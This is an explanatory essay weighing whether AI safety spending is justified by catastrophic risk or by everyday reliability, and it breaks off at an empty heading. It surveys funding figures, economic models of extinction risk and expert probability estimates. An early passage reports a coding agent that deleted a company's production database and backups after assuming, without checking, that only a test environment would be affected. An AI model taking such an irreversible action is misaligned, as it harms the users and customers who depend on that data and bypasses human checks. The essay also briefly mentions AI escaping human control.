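# Is AI Safety Spending Justified by the Risk of Catastrophe or by Everyday Reliability?

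## What AI safety money buys and how spending on it is justified

AI safety spending is the money, staff and computing power used to prevent harm from AI systems. Its defenders justify it in two ways. The catastrophe case is that it lowers the probability of a disaster on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The reliability case is that it reduces ordinary failures and accidents and makes AI more useful.

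An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, is a clear example of an ordinary failure. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent (an AI program that can act on live computer systems) deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent tried to fix a mismatch of login credentials by deleting a storage volume, assuming without checking that this would affect only a test environment. The cloud provider's interface required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Rental firms could not find bookings for customers who had come to collect their cars. PocketOS had its data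 back two days later, Geo News reported in *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*.

Anthropic has warned of much more severe harms. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, it told investors that people could use AI to design biological weapons and that highly autonomous AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen could kill millions of people. If an AI system escaped human control, people might never regain it. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is by definition irreversible.

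### Two definitions of AI safety

People use the phrase "AI safety" for work against both everyday and catastrophic harms, but they disagree about whether it should cover both. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes two usages. Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. These harms include deleted databases, engineered pandemics, biased decisions, breaches of privacy and misinformation. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harms from future systems.

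Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but often talk and act according to the narrow one. Their examples include the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which opens with accidents and misuse in general and then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks. They also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates their likelihood. They argue that this view would exclude philosophical work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and many proposals for regulation.

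Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition partly on practical grounds. How a field is defined affects which projects get priority and which experts politicians listen to, so a narrow definition can cause useful work to be overlooked before anyone has compared it with the alternatives. That is a good reason to include every kind of harm in the comparison, but a funder who adopts the broad definition still has to decide whether the next grant goes to preventing pandemics or preventing deleted databases.

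### Who pays, and how much

Four kinds of payer fund this work: AI companies, governments, philanthropists and investors. Each keeps its accounts in a different way.

AI companies disclose little about their spending on safety. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic gave no figure for spending on safety research and called the returns on it unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The closest available figure is safety's share of computing power, one of the measures Anthropic proposed to publish in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that the company used for AI research went to safety, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves.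 Both figures exclude salaries, and both are lower because Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so a small share of computing power does not necessarily mean a small effort.

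Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $356 million. This result is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because the calculation applies a figure from one week to half a year and the $5.93 billion includes the staff's everyday use of Claude.

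OpenAI has reported that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure measures the extra computing needed to monitor AI systems at work. It cannot be compared with Anthropic's 6% because it is not a share of OpenAI's budget.

Government sums are much smaller, at least in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main federal office for testing advanced AI, has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Washington think tank IFP. Of that, $10 million is a regular appropriation and the rest comes from a loan. This figure covers CAISI's evaluations, standards and monitoring, but not spending by other agencies. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to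 carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, and that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its budget that Britain spends on its own evaluation centre.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown fastest. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Those figures cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). Biosecurity has a separate budget, with more than $150 million so far in 2026, although engineered pandemics are among the dangers people fear from AI.

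Other foundations are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors, projects $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic. Its estimates for all funders total roughly $1.8 billion, compared with about $550 million in 2025. Many of these figures are best guesses. For example, the Longview figure comes from doubling the growth of the first half-year. Some money is also counted twice because one funder gives it to another.

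How much the OpenAI Foundation spends on AI safety depends on what counts as AI safety. Its grants fall under a programme for "AI resilience", and Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas for it: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on critical systems, human control of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants when Zaremba wrote. A supporter of the Catastrophic Conception would count some of that money as AI safety spending, while a supporter of the Safety Conception would count nearly all of it.

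New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* reports that investors put about $369 million into AI safety companies in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first part of 2026. New Market Pitch, which sells market research, decided which deals qualified, and it counted 20 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The figures measure money raised, which companies may spend over several years and on sales staff as well as research. Unlike foundations, investors also expect a profit.

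The four figures can't be meaningfully added together, because one is a share of computing power, another a public budget, another a set of grants and the last a stake in businesses. Older totals are unreliable too. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) put global spending in 2024 at "just over $100m" and compared it with the economist Charles Jones's estimate that the United States alone should spend 1% to 8% of its GDP each year. Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that $100 million in 2024. Still, spending has grown since the start of the decade. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million in 2020, a figure that *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* repeats, and philanthropists alone now expect to give dozens of times as much.

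### The form of a spending case

Whether any of these sums is too large or too small depends on what the money prevents. Every economic argument for safety spending has roughly the same form. A programme is worth its cost if

probability of the harm × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the programme.

The expected loss is the product of the first two terms. If an accident costing $100 billion has a 10% chance of happening over some period, the expected loss is $10 billion. A programme that cuts the risk by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, reduces the expected loss by $1 billion, which justifies spending up to $1 billion on it.

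"A tenth" here means a tenth of the existing risk, so the programme lowers the chance of the accident from 10% to 9%. A reader who took it to mean ten percentage points would think the programme eliminated the risk and would value it at $10 billion.

The same formula covers ordinary failures, with the expected number of failures in place of the probability. A million failures a year at $10,000 each also make an expected loss of $10 billion, and a programme that prevents a tenth of them is also worth $1 billion a year. The arithmetic therefore favours neither the catastrophe case nor the reliability case. Both require an estimate of every term, and an error in any estimate changes the result in proportion. If the chance of the $100 billion accident is really 1%, for example, the same programme justifies only $100 million a year. A critic can also accept a high probability and an enormous loss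 but still reject a programme because they think it removes almost none of the risk.

The formula treats a sure saving of $1 billion as equal to a 1% chance of averting a $100 billion loss. People who buy insurance don't follow that rule, because they pay more than their expected loss to avoid a small chance of ruin. A funder who feels the same way about disasters will pay somewhat more to prevent them than the amount the formula gives.

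### The next dollar and the average dollar

Funders of AI safety research are usually deciding whether to add to existing spending, and the average return on past spending can mislead them. Suppose a $500 million programme has prevented $1 billion of expected loss, an average of $2 for every dollar spent. If the first $100 million prevented $800 million of that loss, the remaining $400 million prevented only $200 million, or 50 cents for every dollar. The programme as a whole was worth its cost, but the last $400 million should not have been spent. Funders therefore need to know the return on the next dollar, which economists call its marginal value.

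Each additional dollar often achieves less as spending rises, because funders take the best opportunities first. In global health, for example, both Coefficient Giving and the charity evaluator GiveWell lowered the return they require from a grant in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. GiveWell lowered its requirement from eight times its benchmark to six while it was preparing to give away far more money.

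AI safety may be following the same path, but the evidence points to a different limit. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time and has more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its grantmaking team, describes critical gaps that have drawn no good applications, and says that filling them by headhunting takes far more staff time per dollar than ordinary grantmaking. If that is right, another $10 million may do little without someone to find founders to fill those gaps, and one more able grantmaker may do a great deal. Coefficient Giving is hiring, so it has reason to stress the shortage. Even so, after such fast growth, spending in 2020 or 2024 is a poor guide to what a dollar buys now. A funder also has to consider additionality, the part of its effect that would not have happened otherwise.

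### Three meanings of "the case rests on"

Someone who says that the case for AI safety spending rests on catastrophe, or on reliability, may mean any of these:

- the case would fail without that benefit, because the remaining benefits would not cover the cost;
- that benefit supplies most of the expected gain;
- that benefit is what moves the people who pay.

The benefit that supplies most of a programme's gain can differ from the benefits needed to justify its cost. For example, a $1 billion programme might prevent $3 billion of expected loss from catastrophes and $1.2 billion from ordinary failures. Preventing catastrophes would supply about 70% of the gain, but the programme would be justified without it, since $1.2 billion is still more than the cost. If the programme instead prevented $600 million of expected loss from catastrophes and $700 million from ordinary failures, it would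 need both benefits to cover its cost, even though reliability would supply slightly more than half of the gain.

Calculating the benefits of AI safety work cannot show why funders pay for it. Some cite both preventing catastrophe and everyday reliability. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. Other funders emphasize one reason. Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly because AI could transform the world within a few years, while British ministers present the £27 million Alignment Project as a way to build trust and encourage adoption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

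The reason a funder gives for safety spending can also change with the audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the prospectus as an attempt to sound like a normal company, one that mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a prosaic matter. Anthropic wrote the prospectus for investors, so it is better evidence of what the company thinks shareholders will accept than of why it funds safety research.

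## The calculation that starts from the chance of catastrophe

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), is the most detailed attempt to work out what preventing an AI catastrophe is worth. It begins with a short argument. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person. US output per head is about $85,000 a year, so an average American should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove the risk.

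The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, the sum a population will pay for small cuts in risk that together save one life on average. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they pay $10 million and can expect one fewer death. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists get such figures by asking people what they would pay or by observing what they do, such as buying smoke alarms and bike helmets or accepting extra pay for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wages. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

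Jones applies this price to a 1% risk, a hundred times larger than 1 in 10,000. Simple multiplication stops working when the risk is large enough. Avoiding a 10% risk, for example, would be worth $1 million a person, which most people do not have. People could still pay the sum for a 1% risk if they spread it over time, since it buys protection for the 40 or so years that an average American has left. Jones suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate if the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years.

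All of this assumes that the money removes the whole risk, so Jones also needs a model of how spending affects risk.

Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. His papers on AI risk predate the move. He ends the 2025 paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, a policy an AI company would not obviously want.

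### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones got the idea for the calculation from the pandemic. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, which reduced GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so Jones argues that a similar effort could be worthwhile.

The comparison shows that a rich country will bear a large cost to avoid a risk of this size, but not that the cost was right. Jones himself says there is little sense that the 4% was optimal. The pandemic was also short, while he proposes spending for a decade. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid Covid-19, based on an early mortality estimate of 0.44%. That estimate and the AI calculation both use the value of a statistical life, so one isn't independent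 support for the other.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised a different difficulty in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. He pointed out that Covid-19 was plainly killing people and the cost of fighting it was well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He offered climate change as another benchmark, where the trends are more predictable and the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on mitigation and prevention.

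### Jones's model

In the model, people decide once how much of their income to give up for safety. They then spend that share every year until a single moment of danger, which either kills everyone or passes. The chance of extinction after spending is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx)

where

- δ0 is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything, 1% in the baseline;
- φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, 50% in the baseline;
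- x is the amount each person spends, as a share of income;
- N is the number of people, which Jones sets to 1 for convenience;
- α is the effectiveness of spending, which determines how quickly the removable risk shrinks.

The first term, (1 − φ)δ0, is the risk that spending cannot reduce. The second shrinks towards zero as spending rises, with each extra dollar removing less risk than the one before.

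α is hard to judge intuitively, so Jones derives it from ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on safety for one year. He assumes that ξ is 50%. The danger arrives after T = 10 years, so αN = −10 × ln(1 − 0.5), or about 6.93.

In the baseline, spending one year's GDP over ten years means spending a tenth of GDP each year, so x = 0.1. Then αNx is 0.693 and exp(−0.693) is 0.5, so the removable half of the risk falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. The other 0.5% stays, so the total falls from 1% to 0.75%, the figure Jones gave in slides in August 2025.

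People in the model should go on spending until the last dollar costs them as much as it saves. This gives the condition

exp(αNx) = αNφδ0 · βV/u′(c)

V is the value of the life people would have after the danger has passed, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Dividing by u′(c), the value of an extra dollar of consumption today, turns the result into years of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumed in 2023. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left after a decade, which lowers the 180 to 135, and discounting at 1% a year lowers it further to about 122. Jones also assumes that people value an extra dollar more as they have less left, with someone whose consumption halves valuing it four times as much. This keeps the spending the model calculates from exceeding what people have.

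With the baseline values the two sides are equal when people spend 15.8% of GDP a year, and the risk of extinction falls to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

- If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount falls to 8.3% of GDP, and if it is 2%, it rises to 23.2%.
- If money can remove only 20% of the risk, it falls to 5.9%.
- If a year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk, it falls to 7.2%. If a year's GDP removes 80%, it also falls, to 12.5%, because a smaller sum does most of the work.
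- If a life is worth $5 million, it falls to 8.3%.
- If the danger is 20 years away, it falls to 10.2%, since people have longer to spend.

### The risk below which spending stops

Whether to spend anything at all depends on the first dollar, because every later dollar achieves less. At zero spending, the condition says that the first dollar is worth spending only if αNφδ0·βV/u′(c) is greater than 1. With the baseline values this product is 6.93 × 0.5 × 122 × δ0, or about 423 × δ0. If the risk is 1%, the first dollar returns $4.23. If the risk is 1/423, about 0.24%, it returns exactly a dollar, and below that the best amount is zero. (Jones simplifies the same calculation by using 5 for αN and 120 for the value of life, which gives 0.33%.)

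The justified spending rises steeply around this threshold. Under Jones's equation, a risk of 0.24% over the decade justifies spending practically nothing, 0.26% justifies 1% of GDP a year, and 0.3% justifies 2.7%. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction to within two hundredths of a percentage point, but in the US that difference would raise the justified spending from practically nothing to about $300 billion a year.

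Jones deals with the uncertainty by solving the model 10 million times with random values. He varies the initial risk (0% to 2%), the removable share (0% to 100%), the share that spending a year's GDP would remove (0% to 99%), the value of a life ($5 million to $15 million), and the time until the danger (5 to 20 years). Every value within each range is equally likely.

| Assumptions | Average best spending, share of GDP | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
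|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, living people only | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Risk of 0–2%, descendants count | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of 0–10%, living people only | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In the basic case, the optimal level of spending on AI safety falls between zero and 1% of GDP in only 1.8% of the model's runs. Current spending is in that range. In the other runs, the optimal level is either zero or vastly more than the world spends now.

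The averages also depend heavily on the ranges chosen. Drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2% sets the average risk at 1%, whereas someone who thinks the danger is almost certainly negligible would draw most of the values from near zero. The result holds across many combinations of Jones's inputs, but the simulation doesn't test whether those inputs are right.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

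The figures already given show a more basic problem with the baseline. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, and spending it cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 per person, so the country would spend more than three times what it gets back.

Jones's preferred amount, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, also seems to cost more than it is worth. The spending adds up to 1.58 years of output, or about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person.

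Jones makes a mistake with units. He lets ten years of spending reduce the risk, but his equation includes only one year of the cost. He measures the value of life in years of consumption, so the cost should be in years of consumption too, and giving up 15.8% of income for a decade costs ten times as much as giving it up for a year. When the equation includes all ten years, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk returns 42 cents instead of $4.23, so the best amount to spend is zero. The risk needed to justify any spending rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%.

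| Chance of extinction without spending | Best spending in Jones's equation, share of GDP a year | Best spending with all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 3% | 27% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

Jones published the middle figures for 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and the rest follow from his equation. Of his eleven variations on the baseline, only the one that counts descendants would still justify any spending. The averages in the simulation would also fall, and more runs would end at zero. These numbers come from the March 2025 version of the paper. In the abstract of the book chapter he published later, Jones still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

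This doesn't refute the short argument, which makes no assumption about how much risk the money would remove. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person at the official value of life. But the inference from that value to a budget fails, at least for a 1% risk and Jones's guess about effectiveness. It would hold for a higher risk. In the survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10% depending on the question, and a 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year even with the full cost.

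More effective spending would also restore it. Jones's guess is about the effect of spending an entire year of US output, about $30 trillion, and his curve assumes that the first billion is only slightly more effective than the average billion. That seems pessimistic for a field where funders still describe important gaps that no one is working on. In the August 2025 slides, Jones called spending $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". Over ten years that is about $3,000 a person, so it would pay for itself, before discounting, if it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.97%. On his baseline curve it lowers the risk only to 0.99%, so the programme would need to be about three times as effective as the curve assumes to cover its cost.

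Lashkari objected to other parts of the framework. People in the model choose their spending once, but in reality they would learn about the danger as AI develops and could adjust. Many proposals for reducing the risk would also slow AI development, so safety spending and the pace of development are hard to separate. And some outcomes that people call existential, such as an extreme concentration of power, involve no deaths, so the value of a statistical life can't measure their harm. The same is true of a permanent loss of human control in which everyone survives, which is one of the disasters the catastrophe case is about.

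### How much risk is worth taking

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, had earlier asked whether to build AI at all, and how large a one-off chance of extinction would be worth accepting if it raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends mainly on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is close to 1, a 35% chance of extinction is acceptable. At 2 the limit falls to 4.9%, and at 3 to 1.9%. With a coefficient above 1, there is a ceiling on how well off consumption can make anyone, so even infinite wealth would raise the limit at 2 only to 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, and so doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits at 2 and 3 rise to 29% and 26.5%. This is because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and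 a person who might die of either cancer or AI cares about the total risk of dying. On these assumptions, someone could accept a large risk from AI and still want to spend heavily on reducing it, since the benefits would be just as large with a lower risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter limit. They imagine a planner choosing between two futures. In one, humans stay in charge, and the economy grows by 1.75% a year forever with no risk from AI. In the other, AI that can do every economically valuable task takes over the main decisions. The economy then grows by 30% a year, unless the AI is misaligned, in which case everyone dies immediately. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner should choose the AI future only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

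Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% is the chance of catastrophe above which their planner would prefer not to have the AI. It happens to be close to the 0.24% in Jones's 2025 equation, but that figure is the chance below which safety spending is a waste of money.

Growiec and Prettner's limit should be compared with Jones's limits of 4.9% and 1.9%, which also assume that AI does not lengthen lives. Their limit is stricter than Jones's, even though they assume three times as much growth. They also consider a danger that Jones leaves out, that an AI could be well aligned at first and go wrong later. If the extinction hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, their planner never accepts the AI future.

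The limits differ mostly because they are based on different values for a year of life. Jones values it at six years of consumption, or about $250,000, to match the official value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner instead set the value of life to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and measure today's consumption against that minimum. Their results fit a ratio of about 47,000 between today's consumption and the minimum, which at American levels of consumption puts the minimum at roughly a dollar a year. People so far above the minimum have almost nothing to gain from growth and a great deal to lose by dying. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or about 70 times Jones's figure. If today's consumption were 100 times the minimum instead, the same formula would give a limit of about 6%.

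Risk aversion matters even more. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model accepts a 45% chance of extinction, but with a coefficient of 2 it accepts only about 0.001%. They prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find them. They also warn that the people who decide, such as the heads of AI companies, may be unusually willing to gamble.

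Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety. With a coefficient of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To remove a 1% chance at the start and a further 1% chance 50 years later, the planner would still give up more than 10%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. But these figures assume that the risk is certain to be removed, which no research programme can guarantee. The calculation also doesn't estimate how much risk a given amount of spending would remove, so it supports placing a high value on safety but can't show how much to spend on research.

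### Whether the case needs future generations

The calculation so far leaves out people who might live in the future. Longtermists, who focus on humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be bad mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. If the case for AI safety spending depended on that premise, anyone who rejected the premise could also reject the spending.

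Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need the premise. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord has estimated the risks over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it is constant. Five billion is at least five ninths of the world's population, so on these estimates an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

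They then list measures against all three dangers, including better protective equipment, vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points.
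2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, they are worth $646 billion today.

The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test with cautious assumptions. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think that a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

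Their argument is stronger for the package than for AI safety in particular. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in their itemised costs, and nearly all the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only prevented outbreaks like Covid-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. The $10 billion for AI has to be justified separately. On the cautious assumptions above, it needs to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000, to be worth spending. That is roughly 0.15% of Ord's estimate of the AI risk for a decade. People who think the risk is far smaller, or that current research does nothing to reduce it, can still reject the AI spending.

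Shulman and Thornley also think the longtermist argument would justify too much sacrifice. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worth making for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. A government that acted on this could build self-sustaining underground colonies and pay researchers not to work on risky technologies, but it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund these measures. Voters would not accept this, so a democratic government can't base its policy on the argument.

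This is an objection to using the argument to guide governments. It doesn't show that the premise is false, and a private donor who accepts the premise has no voters to answer to. Shulman and Thornley reply that longtermists would gain little by asking governments for more, because the measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test already remove most of the risk that money can remove. In their example, two safeguards against engineered pathogens would each halve a 1% risk, so the first one adopted removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point. How well this reply applies to AI depends on which measures are effective. The longtermist and cost-benefit policies will be close if research at a few billion dollars a year removes most of that risk, but they could be far apart if only a long and costly slowdown would.

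The calculation still gives some weight to future generations. Many people care about what happens after they die, and a government can count what they would pay to help the people who live later. If Americans would give an average of $5 each a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges that help survivors rebuild after a disaster.

Jones tests the effect of a similarly modest concern for the future. He adds one future generation, the same size as the present population, and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises the best level of spending in his equation from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Even a small weight on descendants therefore makes a large difference, without counting the trillions of possible people in longtermist arguments.

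Caring more about the future can make people either more or less cautious about building AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones also tried a lower discount rate in a scenario where AI brings infinite consumption. With a risk aversion of 2 and no medical gains, the lower rate reduced the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more was at stake. When AI also halved the death rate, the lower rate raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. That calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and Lashkari asked whether human extinction is the same as the sum of individual deaths. Someone who thinks extinction is worse has a reason to spend more on safety that the value of a statistical life doesn't include.

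Whether the interests of living people are enough to justify the spending depends on how effective it is. With a 1% risk, Jones's baseline effectiveness and the full ten years of cost, the best amount to spend is zero if only living people count and 4.9% of GDP a year if one future generation counts as well. Shulman and Thornley don't need to count future generations because they are much more optimistic about how far spending reduces the risk. On their assumptions, $400 billion lowers an American's risk of death by about twelve times as much as it would on Jones's curve.

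## Whether the probability and the effect of spending can be estimated

Justifying AI safety spending by the risk of catastrophe requires estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how much spending reduces that risk. Nobody has measured either. The probabilities come almost entirely from asking people, and their answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Where the probabilities come from

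The most familiar figure comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Of the 2,778 participants, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The question did not specify a date by which this would happen. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked the audience a similar question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%, but people who attend such an event are not a random sample.

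The Forecasting Research Institute asks about a specific event by a specific date, and compares the answers of AI experts with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting things like elections and wars. For its newest figures, it asked a panel in May and June 2026 whether AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to Insider.gr's account of a Bloomberg article, the median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance by 2030 at 0.01%.

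The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to look for the source of their disagreement (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

| Who estimated | Event caused by AI | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar permanent loss of power | No date | 5% |
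| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | 2.4% |
| Worried experts in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |

The definition of the event can matter more than the choice of expert. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a 2% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, and the same experts gave a 62% chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18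 of 24 risks, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe within five years above 10%. None of these figures is an estimate of the probability of extinction.

Estimates of the probability also depend on how fast AI is assumed to advance. The median expert on the 2026 panel puts the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI advances slowly up to 2030, and at 5% if it advances rapidly.

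Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, with no time limit, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, calls any estimate a wild guess but thinks doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10% within a decade seemed not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading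 AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

### How much the disagreement matters

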